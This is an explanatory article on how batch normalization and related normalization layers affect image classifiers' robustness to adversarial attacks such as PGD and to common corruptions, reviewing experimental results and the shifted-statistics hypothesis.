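# Batch normalization and the adversarial vulnerability of image classifiers

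## Batch normalization, adversarial examples and common corruptions

Batch normalization (BN) puts a neural network's intermediate values on a common scale. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training, and it soon became an ordinary part of image classifiers. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, still count normalization layers among the standard components of modern architectures. BN usually raises a classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images. But Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, and Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found that it also tends to lower accuracy on images that an attacker has slightly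 altered.

### The batch normalization layer

An image classifier is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by learned weights, adds a learned constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the network's activations. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel, with one entry per position.

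Training proceeds on small random groups of images called mini-batches. For each channel, BN takes all the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that the channel produces on the current mini-batch and computes their mean and variance:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)^2 .$$

It then standardizes each value and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

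$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta .$$

The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. The count $m$ covers every position in every image, so 32 images with a 16 by 16 grid give 8,192 values for computing each channel's mean and variance. Each channel also has its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Ioffe and Szegedy placed the layer between the weights and the nonlinear function. This makes the bias redundant, because subtracting the mean removes any constant, and $\beta$ takes over its role. If the network learned a $\gamma$ equal to the standard deviation and a $\beta$ equal to the mean, the layer would return its input unchanged, which is why they argued that BN does not reduce the network's capacity.

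### Training mode and inference mode

In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current mini-batch. The same photograph therefore produces slightly different activations depending on which other photographs happen to accompany it. That is undesirable once the network is in use, since the label of one picture should not depend on its neighbours. In inference mode the layer instead uses running statistics, which are averages of the batch means and variances that the software stored during training. Writing these fixed numbers as $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$, the layer becomes

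$$y = a x + b, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2+c}}, \qquad b = \beta - a\bar\mu .$$

This is an affine map, which multiplies its input by a constant $a$ and adds a constant $b$. If the layer before it computes $x = w\cdot u$ from an input $u$, then $y = (aw)\cdot u + b$. An engineer can multiply the earlier weights by $a$, set the bias to $b$ and delete the BN layer without changing the outputs. This is known as folding. Wu and He (2018) even say in *Group Normalization* that a network with BN performs no normalization at test time. The trained classifier that an attacker faces could therefore be written without BN layers, so BN can affect its robustness only through the weights learned and the constants stored during training.

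A small example shows how much those constants can matter. If a channel takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2.24. With these statistics fixed, $\gamma = 1$ and $c$ small enough to ignore, a disturbance that shifts the channel by 0.1 shifts the output by 0.1/2.24, or 0.045. If the values are instead 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, the standard deviation is 0.0224 and the same disturbance shifts the output by 4.5.

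After normalization, both channels have the same four values, roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A shift of 0.045 is a twentieth of the gap between neighbouring values, while a shift of 4.5 is larger than the whole range.

### Scale invariance

The second channel in the example is simply the first multiplied by 0.01, and BN maps both to the same output. This holds in general. If every weight before a BN layer grows by a factor $a > 0$, the channel's values, their mean and their standard deviation all grow by $a$, and the factor cancels:

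$$\mathrm{BN}\big((aW)u\big) = \frac{aWu - a\mu}{a\sigma}\,\gamma+\beta = \mathrm{BN}(Wu).$$

The equality leaves out $c$, and Soleymani and colleagues state it only for positive factors, since a negative factor would flip the sign of the normalized values. In inference mode, it also holds only if the running statistics match the rescaled weights. Ioffe and Szegedy valued the property because it makes training less fragile. The gradient with respect to the weights shrinks by the same factor $a$, so weights that have grown large change more slowly, and higher learning rates become safe.

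Scale invariance also qualifies the worked example. If the second channel had low variance only because its weights were 100 times smaller, a given change to the image would shift it by 0.001 instead of 0.1, and the normalized shift would again be 0.045. Low variance is therefore harmless by itself, and amplification arises when a channel varies little across natural images but shifts a lot under some other change to the input.

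### Layer, instance and group normalization

Several normalization layers introduced after batch normalization use the same formula and differ only in which values share a mean and a variance. The table uses Wu and He's definitions and gives the error rates they measured for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Layer | Values that share one mean and variance | Validation error |
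|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One channel, across all positions and all images in the mini-batch | 23.6% |
| Layer normalization | One image, across all channels and positions | 25.3% |
| Instance normalization | One image and one channel, across all positions | 28.4% |
| Group normalization | One image and one group of channels, across all positions | 24.1% |

Group normalization with a single group is layer normalization, and with one channel per group it is instance normalization. None of the three uses other images, so they work identically in training and at test time and need no running statistics. They recompute their mean and variance for every input, including an attacked one, so they cannot be folded into the preceding layer. They are useful comparisons for batch normalization because a loss of robustness that appears with all four methods cannot come from the mini-batch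 alone.

Batch normalization had the lowest error in these tests, which used 32 images per processor. With two images per processor, its error rose to 34.7%, compared with 24.1% for group normalization, because two images give a poor estimate of the mean and variance.

### Adversarial perturbations and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image, chosen to make the classifier misclassify it. Researchers bound its size with a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each image in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 0.03 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.03\sqrt{3072}$, about 1.66. An attacker limited to that $\ell_2$ norm could instead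 make much larger changes to a few pixels.

Published perturbation sizes are comparable only on the same pixel scale. A limit of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 is about 3% of the range. Galloway and colleagues used a limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 images that they had rescaled to run from −2 to 2. That is under 1% of the range, or roughly 2 on the usual scale.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can be enough. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $k$, an attacker who moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\varepsilon k n$. With 3,072 inputs and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, moving each input by only 0.03 raises the sum by 0.92. Random noise of the same size has little effect on the sum, because its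 positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

The same paper turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the quantity that training minimizes) with respect to the image $x$ with label $y$, and takes one step that increases it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. One step is exact for a linear classifier and only approximate for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore repeats a smaller step of size $\alpha$:

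$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

If a step moves the image outside the allowed region around the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back. For an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better.

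Both methods are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, crafts perturbations against it and then applies them to the target. These attacks often succeed. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes attacks on commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google that caused error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries to the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that perturbations transfer because separately trained networks learn the same fragile but predictive patterns, called non-robust features.

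### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack of a stated type and size. The attack must be stated because the score depends on it. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, one of Mądry and colleagues' networks scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Under 7-step PGD transferred from an independently trained copy, it scored 64.2%. A robust accuracy is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation, since a stronger attack may cause errors that a weaker one did not.

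That network was the product of adversarial training, which replaces ordinary training images with images perturbed to raise the current network's loss. Formally, training looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum for each mini-batch, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights. Standard training omits the inner maximum. The gain in robustness had a price: the network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% after standard training.

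### Common corruptions

Most damage to real images is not caused by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built test sets of images with such damage, including CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The main benchmark has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Each type comes at five levels of severity, and an extra type in each group brings the total to 19. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier performs on types of damage it has not seen before.

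Corruption robustness measures average performance over a fixed set of image changes, whereas adversarial robustness measures performance under the worst change within a limit, chosen for a particular classifier. A network can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Papers also define "mean corruption error" differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each ImageNet corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, to adjust for difficulty, and then average the results. Galloway and colleagues use the term for a plain average of error rates on CIFAR-10-C.

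### The 2015 proposal to reduce other regularizers

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced BN mainly to speed up training, but they noticed that it also regularizes the network, making it less likely to fit peculiarities of its training images. The regularization comes from noise, since an image's activations during training depend on the other images randomly drawn into its mini-batch. Networks of the time relied on other regularizers, including dropout, which switches off random activations during training, and weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that BN could partly replace them.

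Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization (BN) on Inception, a large convolutional network for ImageNet. Adding BN alone raised accuracy on held-out images from 72.2% to 72.7%. They then also removed dropout, cut the weight decay penalty by a factor of five, distorted the colour and brightness of the training images less, and used a learning rate 30 times the original. With these changes, the network reached 74.8% after 6 million training steps, while the original had taken 31 million to reach 72.2%.

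The exchange was evaluated only on clean accuracy, and by that measure it was a good one. But networks trained with different regularizers can have the same clean accuracy and quite different sensitivity to small changes in their input. Only two months earlier, Szegedy had co-written the paper on the fast gradient sign method, which reported that dropout and similar general-purpose regularizers did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attack. That result gave little reason to expect that swapping one for another would matter. Later work on defences mostly began from architectures that already contained BN. Galloway and colleagues saw in this practice an unstated assumption that BN does not harm robustness, and they tested it by training the same architectures with and without BN.

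## How much robustness networks lose with batch normalization

To call batch normalization (BN) a cause of vulnerability is to make a claim about an intervention. Take one architecture and one set of training images, train the network with BN layers and again without them, attack both versions in the same way, and compare their robust accuracy. Training involves chance, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds $s$. The effect of BN is the difference between two averages:

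$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\big[R(\text{with BN}, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[R(\text{without BN}, s)\big],$$

where $R$ is robust accuracy under a stated attack. Galloway and colleagues claim that $\Delta$ is negative after standard training, often by ten percentage points or more.

A network without BN can still be vulnerable to attack when $\Delta$ is negative. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a variant redesigned to work without normalization layers. After standard training, both had almost no adversarial robustness.

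### Why VGG networks suit the test

VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and the number in a name such as VGG8 counts the layers with weights. They were designed without BN, so they still work as intended when it is removed. ResNets are harder to test because they were designed to rely on BN. Their skip connections add each block's input to its output, and without BN the activations tend to grow from block to block. An experimenter who removes BN usually has to change the initial weights as well, so the comparison mixes the effects of two changes.

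Galloway and colleagues chose VGG mainly for this reason. It also helped that torchvision, a software library, supplies VGG networks already trained on ImageNet both with and without BN. The drawback is that without BN, they could not train VGG networks of more than 8 layers on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, or more than 13 layers on CIFAR-10.

### VGG networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10

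In the second version of their paper, Galloway and colleagues attacked each network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), starting from the unmodified image. The $\ell_\infty$ limit was 0.03. Because they had rescaled the two data sets differently, this equals about 4 on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale for SVHN and about 2 for CIFAR-10. The $\ell_2$ limit was $0.03\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.66. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly 17 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

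Both versions of VGG8 started at a learning rate of 0.01 and trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) on SVHN and 150 on CIFAR-10. The SVHN figures are averages over five seeds, and the standard errors in the table are at most about one point.

| VGG8, accuracy on | SVHN, without BN | SVHN, with BN | CIFAR-10, without BN | CIFAR-10, with BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.6% | 94.5% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
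| Gaussian noise | 83.6% | 78.1% | 79% | 73% |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD | 27.1% | 10% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| $\ell_2$ PGD | 22.0% | 1.6% | 65.6% | 59.7% |

On both data sets, BN raised accuracy on clean images by one or two points and lowered it by 17 points under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The losses were nearly the same on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to resemble the original, at 15 points under $\ell_\infty$ PGD and 6 points under noise. The losses are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one much-used test set.

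Because BN permits higher learning rates, a comparison at a rate of 0.01 could put BN at a disadvantage. Galloway and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with an initial learning rate of 0.1 for the networks with BN, and trained both versions for up to 350 epochs.

| Layers | Clean, without BN | Clean, with BN | $\ell_\infty$ PGD, without BN | $\ell_\infty$ PGD, with BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
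| 8 | 89.3% | 90.5% | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| 11 | 90.4% | 91.2% | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| 13 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 40.3% | 28.5% |
| 16 | did not train | 92.8% | did not train | 28.9% |
| 19 | did not train | 92.7% | did not train | 30.0% |

The loss was between 10 and 15 points at each depth where both versions trained. The extra depth that BN makes possible did not restore the lost robustness. The 16- and 19-layer networks scored at most 1.5 points more than the 13-layer network with BN, and at least 10 points less than any of the networks without BN. Similarly, on SVHN, networks of 11 to 19 layers with BN scored 19% to 24% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, below the 27.1% of the 8-layer network without BN.

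### WideResNet and the pretrained ImageNet models

Galloway and colleagues also tested a residual network, a WideResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. They replaced most of its BN layers with Fixup, a method that scales the initial weights so that a residual network can train without normalization. One BN layer remained, just before the classifier, so the experiment measures the effect of using much less BN. Over five seeds, the standard network scored 95.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and the Fixup version 94.6%. Under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the standard network scored 14.9% and the Fixup version 20.3%. Under Gaussian noise, the scores were 58% and 69%.

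Architecture mattered more here than BN did. VGG8 with BN scored 35.7% under the same $\ell_\infty$ attack, well above the WideResNet with hardly any BN. Galloway and colleagues suggested that later work should isolate the role of skip connections, because their residual networks did consistently worse.

In tests on ImageNet with torchvision's pretrained VGG networks, the versions with BN had higher top-5 accuracy on clean images and lower top-5 accuracy under attack at all four depths, from 11 to 19 layers. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Under attack, the networks with BN scored 8.5 to 11.0 points lower than those without it; VGG-16 fell from 32.8% to 22.0%. Top-1 scores under attack were all lower than the top-5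 scores, and the loss with BN was 2.4 to 4.2 points.

### Instance, layer and group normalization

Benz and colleagues ran a broader comparison two years later. They trained networks with and without BN on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using the same recipe for both versions. They then attacked the networks using 20-step PGD with smaller perturbation limits, 0.25 in $\ell_2$ and 1/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their tables give one figure per network, with no error bars.

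BN raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in every pair of networks tested. The largest loss was for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where BN raised accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 95.6% but lowered it from 29.2% to 9.2% under $\ell_2$ PGD and from 49.3% to 36.4% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. On ImageNet, no network, with or without BN, kept more than 2.2% top-1 accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, so only the $\ell_2$ results show a clear difference between the networks.

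The experiment also covered the three alternatives to BN that use no statistics from other images. The table gives accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD.

| Data and network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.9% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 62.2% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 51.3% | 39.3% | 31.4% | 42.4% | 39.4% |
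| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.0% | 28.6% | 13.4% | 28.9% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 20.3% |

All 28 normalized networks scored lower than their unnormalized counterparts. Instance normalization gave the lowest score in six of the seven rows. Layer and group normalization usually lowered the score somewhat less than BN did on the VGG networks, but not on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Since all four methods reduced robustness, mechanisms specific to BN, such as mixing information across the mini-batch, can explain at most part of the effect.

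### Losses and gains under common corruptions

The evidence that BN reduces robustness is less consistent when nobody is attacking the classifier. Galloway and colleagues tested VGG8, VGG13 and the WideResNet on all 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. On the four kinds of noise, every network made more errors with BN than without it, at every severity. VGG13 lost the most accuracy. BN lowered its average accuracy on Gaussian noise by 21 points, from 64.5% to 43.6%, and by 26 to 28 points at the three highest severities. It also lost 14 points on impulse noise (scattered extreme pixel values), 14 on shot noise and 11 on speckle noise. The corresponding losses were about 5 to 9 points for VGG8 and 7 to 12 for the WideResNet.

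Averaged over all 19 types, however, BN raised the error rate by only 1.6 to 2.0 points. The four noise types alone would raise VGG13's average by about 3.1 points, so on the other 15 types VGG13 must have done about 1.4 points better on average with BN than without it. This is close to its gain of 1.3 points on clean images.

The effect of BN on individual corruption types varied by network. With BN, VGG8 lost 4.4 points on reduced contrast and 2.0 on JPEG compression, and for most of the other types the difference was no larger than the random error. The WideResNet with BN lost 4.6 points on JPEG compression but gained 4.9 on reduced contrast, 2.8 on snow and 2.3 on spatter. Benz and colleagues also found mixed effects in VGG16, where normalization lowered accuracy under noise but raised it under fog and reduced contrast.

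Even the result for noise does not carry over fully to ImageNet. Under Gaussian noise, BN raised the top-5 accuracy of the pretrained VGG-16 from 60.7% to 65.4% and that of VGG-19 from 64.9% to 68.8%, and it changed the accuracy of the two shallower networks by less than a point. BN had lowered the accuracy of all four under PGD, so networks do not always rank in the same order under noise as under attacks.

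Instance normalization is usually the worst choice under attack, but it clearly outperformed BN on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with BN, instance normalization and group normalization. On CIFAR-10-C, the networks with BN averaged about 74% accuracy, while those with instance or group normalization averaged between 80% and 84%. For ResNet-50 on the corrupted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 43.6% with group normalization, 40.2% with BN and 34.4% with instance normalization. Part of BN's loss under corruption may come from its stored statistics, which the other methods do not use.

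### Gradient masking and the strength of the attacks

A white-box attack can fail because the network's gradients are uninformative, even when a harmful perturbation exists nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it makes robust accuracy look higher than it is. It could make BN falsely appear to reduce robustness only if it inflated the robust accuracy of networks without BN more than that of networks with it.

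One-step attacks can instead make BN appear to improve robustness. Benz and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with BN looked more robust under the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 4/255. VGG16 scored 51.3% with BN and 23.3% without it. They attribute this to the gradient changing direction more quickly around an image in a network with BN, so that one long step often misses. Under PGD, which takes shorter steps, VGG16 did worse with BN than without it.

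The iterative attacks were not all strong either. Every perturbation within Galloway and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03 also lies within their $\ell_2$ limit, because the $\ell_2$ limit equals the $\ell_2$ norm of a 0.03 change to every pixel value. A perfect $\ell_2$ attack would therefore do at least as much damage as the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Yet VGG8 on CIFAR-10 scored higher under the $\ell_2$ attack, by 13 points without BN and by 24 points with it. The $\ell_2$ attack must have missed many adversarial perturbations, so the 6-point loss measured with it is a poor estimate of the true loss.

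The size of the robustness gap between networks with and without BN also depends heavily on the loss that the attacker maximizes. Benz and colleagues repeated PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is computed from the network's raw class scores. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ version of this attack cut the accuracy of the network without BN from 29.2% to 17.1%, while the network with BN only went from 9.2% to 8.7%. The much-cited gap of 20 points thus shrank to about 8. For VGG16, the gap grew from 5 points to 10. In both cases, the network with BN remained less robust.

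Galloway and colleagues used transferred attacks, which do not need the target's gradients, to check for gradient masking. They crafted perturbations on pretrained VGG-11 networks, with and without BN, and used them to attack deeper VGG networks on 2,048 ImageNet images. The table gives the targets' top-1 accuracy.

| Target | VGG-11 source without BN: target without BN | VGG-11 source without BN: target with BN | VGG-11 source with BN: target without BN | VGG-11 source with BN: target with BN |
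|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 37.8% | 42.9% | 58.2% | 45.0% |
| VGG-16 | 43.8% | 49.6% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| VGG-19 | 47.9% | 53.8% | 64.4% | 58.7% |

They compared attacks transferred between networks with and without BN. On VGG-13, for example, the network without BN kept 58.2% against attacks made on the network with BN, while the network with BN kept only 42.9% against attacks made on the one without it. They concluded that gradient masking did not explain their results.

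That comparison changes both the source and the target. Perturbations crafted on the network without BN did more damage to every target in the table, and Benz and colleagues also found that networks without BN make better substitutes for transfer attacks. With the source held fixed, targets without BN did 6 to 13 points better than targets with BN against perturbations from the source with BN, but 5 to 6 points worse against perturbations from the source without BN. The transfer results therefore do not show that BN makes a target easier to fool in general.

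Two results help to rule out severe gradient masking. When the attacker used VGG-11's own gradients, its top-1 accuracy fell to 1.2% without BN and 0.3% with it, whereas perturbations transferred between the two versions left accuracy at 58.8% and 42.4%. If the gradients had been badly misleading, the white-box attack would not have been so much stronger than the transferred one. In the one deep network that Galloway and colleagues tested with more iterations, VGG16 with BN, doubling the steps to 40 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 28.9% to 28.5%.

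### Training settings and clean accuracy

The comparison may also depend on how the networks were trained. Using the same learning rate for both versions is fair in one sense, but a rate that suits a network with BN may not suit one without it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, which allow a partial check, VGG8 lost 17 points of robustness with BN when both versions used a rate of 0.01, and 15 points when the version with BN started at 0.1 and both trained for longer. Unequal learning rates are therefore not needed to produce the effect. Neither research group reports tuning each version separately over many settings, which a full answer would require.

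Newer work has the same problem. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 with BN and 0.0001 without it. Clean accuracy was 86.0% with BN and 79.4% without it, a gap of 6.6 points, compared with the 1.8 points that Benz and colleagues found for the same architecture. If the gain in clean accuracy from BN varies this much with the training recipe, the loss in robustness probably varies too.

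The training settings for the pretrained ImageNet models are unknown. Galloway and colleagues took the consistent results as a sign that the effect does not depend on particular settings, but the four pairs came from one library and could all share an unrecorded difference in training settings. The VGG results on ImageNet in Benz and colleagues' tables come from the same library, so they do not resolve this doubt. Benz and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 themselves, which makes those results better evidence on this point.

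BN might reduce robustness only because it raises clean accuracy, if more accurate networks are generally more fragile. Comparisons between networks with similar clean accuracy give mixed results. On CIFAR-10, VGG11 without BN and VGG8 with BN were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 90.4% and 90.5%, but scored 53.7% and 40.6% under attack. But VGG13 without BN was slightly more accurate on clean images than VGG11 with BN and slightly less robust, scoring 40.3% under attack against 43.8%. The networks in each pair also differ in depth.

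The other normalization layers provide a cleaner test of whether gains in clean accuracy explain the loss of robustness. In six of the 28 cases in Benz and colleagues' comparison, normalization lowered both clean and robust accuracy, so a gain in clean accuracy cannot explain the lost robustness. For example, instance normalization lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.6% to 68.0% on clean images and from 28.0% to 13.7% under attack. The argument is strongest for instance normalization, which accounts for four of the six cases. None of the six involves BN. Galloway and colleagues' MNIST experiments provide better evidence for BN, because clean accuracy hardly changed while robust accuracy fell sharply.

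### Comparisons since 2021

These experiments and the networks they tested are now several years old. Neither group used AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that later became a common standard for measuring robustness. More recent matched comparisons are scarce, and the most informative one adds a further constraint to training.

*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while limiting each convolutional and fully connected layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. It compared five ways of enforcing the limit, each with and without BN. With the paper's own method, removing BN lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1% and raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 24.5% to 41.4%. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 56.3%.

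With the four older methods, removing BN improved robustness to PGD in two cases and reduced it in two. The two reductions are weak evidence about robustness because those networks had barely learned the task, with clean accuracies of 19.8% and 39.4%. Deep Layer Aggregation, a more complex architecture, did not train at all without BN under the default settings. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats the same ResNet-18 measurements, so it adds no independent confirmation.

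There is even less evidence for modern convolutional networks. ConvNeXt, a redesign of ResNet that borrows from transformers, replaces BN with layer normalization. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) converted a ResNet into a ConvNeXt one change at a time, including the switch to layer normalization, but its table for plain training gives only clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues' results suggest that layer normalization would not restore the robustness of an unnormalized network, but a figure for ConvNeXt can't be inferred from results on a ResNet-50.

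Most work from 2025 and 2026 studies related questions instead. Zeise and Vlaar, in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, vary how the BN layers learn during adversarial training. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) is about what networks reveal about their training images. Soleymani and colleagues test networks with BN under random noise of different structures. There is good evidence that BN reduces robustness in older networks, but few studies have measured the size of the loss in current architectures under current attacks.

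## Stored batch statistics that no longer fit the input

In inference mode, a batch normalization (BN) layer normalizes activations using running statistics stored during training. BN could make a classifier fragile in two ways. The running statistics may be wrong for attacked or noisy images, causing the layer to rescale their activations badly. Training with BN may also produce weights that make the classifier too sensitive to small changes in the image, whichever statistics the layer uses.

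An experiment can separate the effect of the stored statistics from that of the weights by keeping the weights fixed, replacing the running statistics with values that fit the altered images, and measuring accuracy again. A BN network in inference mode computes the same function as some network without BN, so any fragility that remains after the statistics are corrected must come from the weights.

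The stored values rarely cause problems on unmodified images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) notes that in ordinary classification the batch statistics usually converge to the running statistics by the end of training. On altered images, the two can differ. For example, a channel might have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 2.24. If a perturbation raises every value by 1, normalizing with the stored statistics gives −0.89, 0, 0.89 and 1.79 instead of the usual −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Recomputing the mean from the perturbed values restores the usual outputs.

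Recomputing the batch statistics removes only changes that the images in a batch share. If a perturbation raises the channel's values for some images and lowers them for others, the mean may not change. Networks without BN also have outdated constants, because their weights and biases were fitted to clean images.

### The shifted-statistics hypothesis

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, argued that BN networks are vulnerable because their stored statistics are outdated. They attacked the CIFAR-10 validation images with PGD, passed them through a trained ResNet-20 and compared each channel's batch statistics with the stored ones. The two did not match, and the channels with large mismatches tended to be the same from batch to batch.

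That alone does not show that the mismatch causes errors, because an attack works by changing activations and would be expected to cause some shift in any network. Awais and colleagues therefore replaced the stored mean and variance with those of the batch being classified, which consisted of 128 attacked images. They did not retrain the network. The table gives accuracy with stored and with batch statistics. Attack limits are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network is ResNet-18 for ImageNet and ResNet-20 for the other data sets.

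| Data | Limit | Clean, stored | Clean, batch | PGD, stored | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.2 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9% | 58.7% | 7.3% | 18.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 19.0% |

Accuracy under attack at least doubled on every data set, even where clean accuracy fell by 5 or 10 points, but the gain depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 29.1% to 55.1%, while VGG16's rose only from 53.7% to 57.6%. VGG networks provide the clearest evidence that BN reduces robustness, so the small gain on VGG16 is hard to explain under the hypothesis.

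Awais and colleagues also predicted that networks without stored statistics would be more robust. Under PGD, a ResNet-20 scored 23.8% with BN, 29.0% with no normalization, 30.1% with layer normalization and 39.0% with Fixup initialization. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, however, Fixup scored 17.9% and BN 23.7%, which contradicts their statement that the alternatives always outperform BN.

The sizes of these differences do not fit the hypothesis well either. If outdated statistics explained why the BN network is less robust than the unnormalized one, correcting them should raise its accuracy to about 29%. It rose to 46.6%, so using batch statistics must do more than undo a harm specific to BN. Outdated statistics also cannot explain why instance, layer and group normalization lowered robustness in Benz and colleagues' comparison, because these methods do not store statistics.

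### RobustNorm

Classifying with batch statistics needs a large batch, which many applications lack. Awais and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they computed BN's statistics from very small batches. They proposed a replacement layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{r^{\,p}}, \qquad r = \max_i x_i - \min_i x_i .$$

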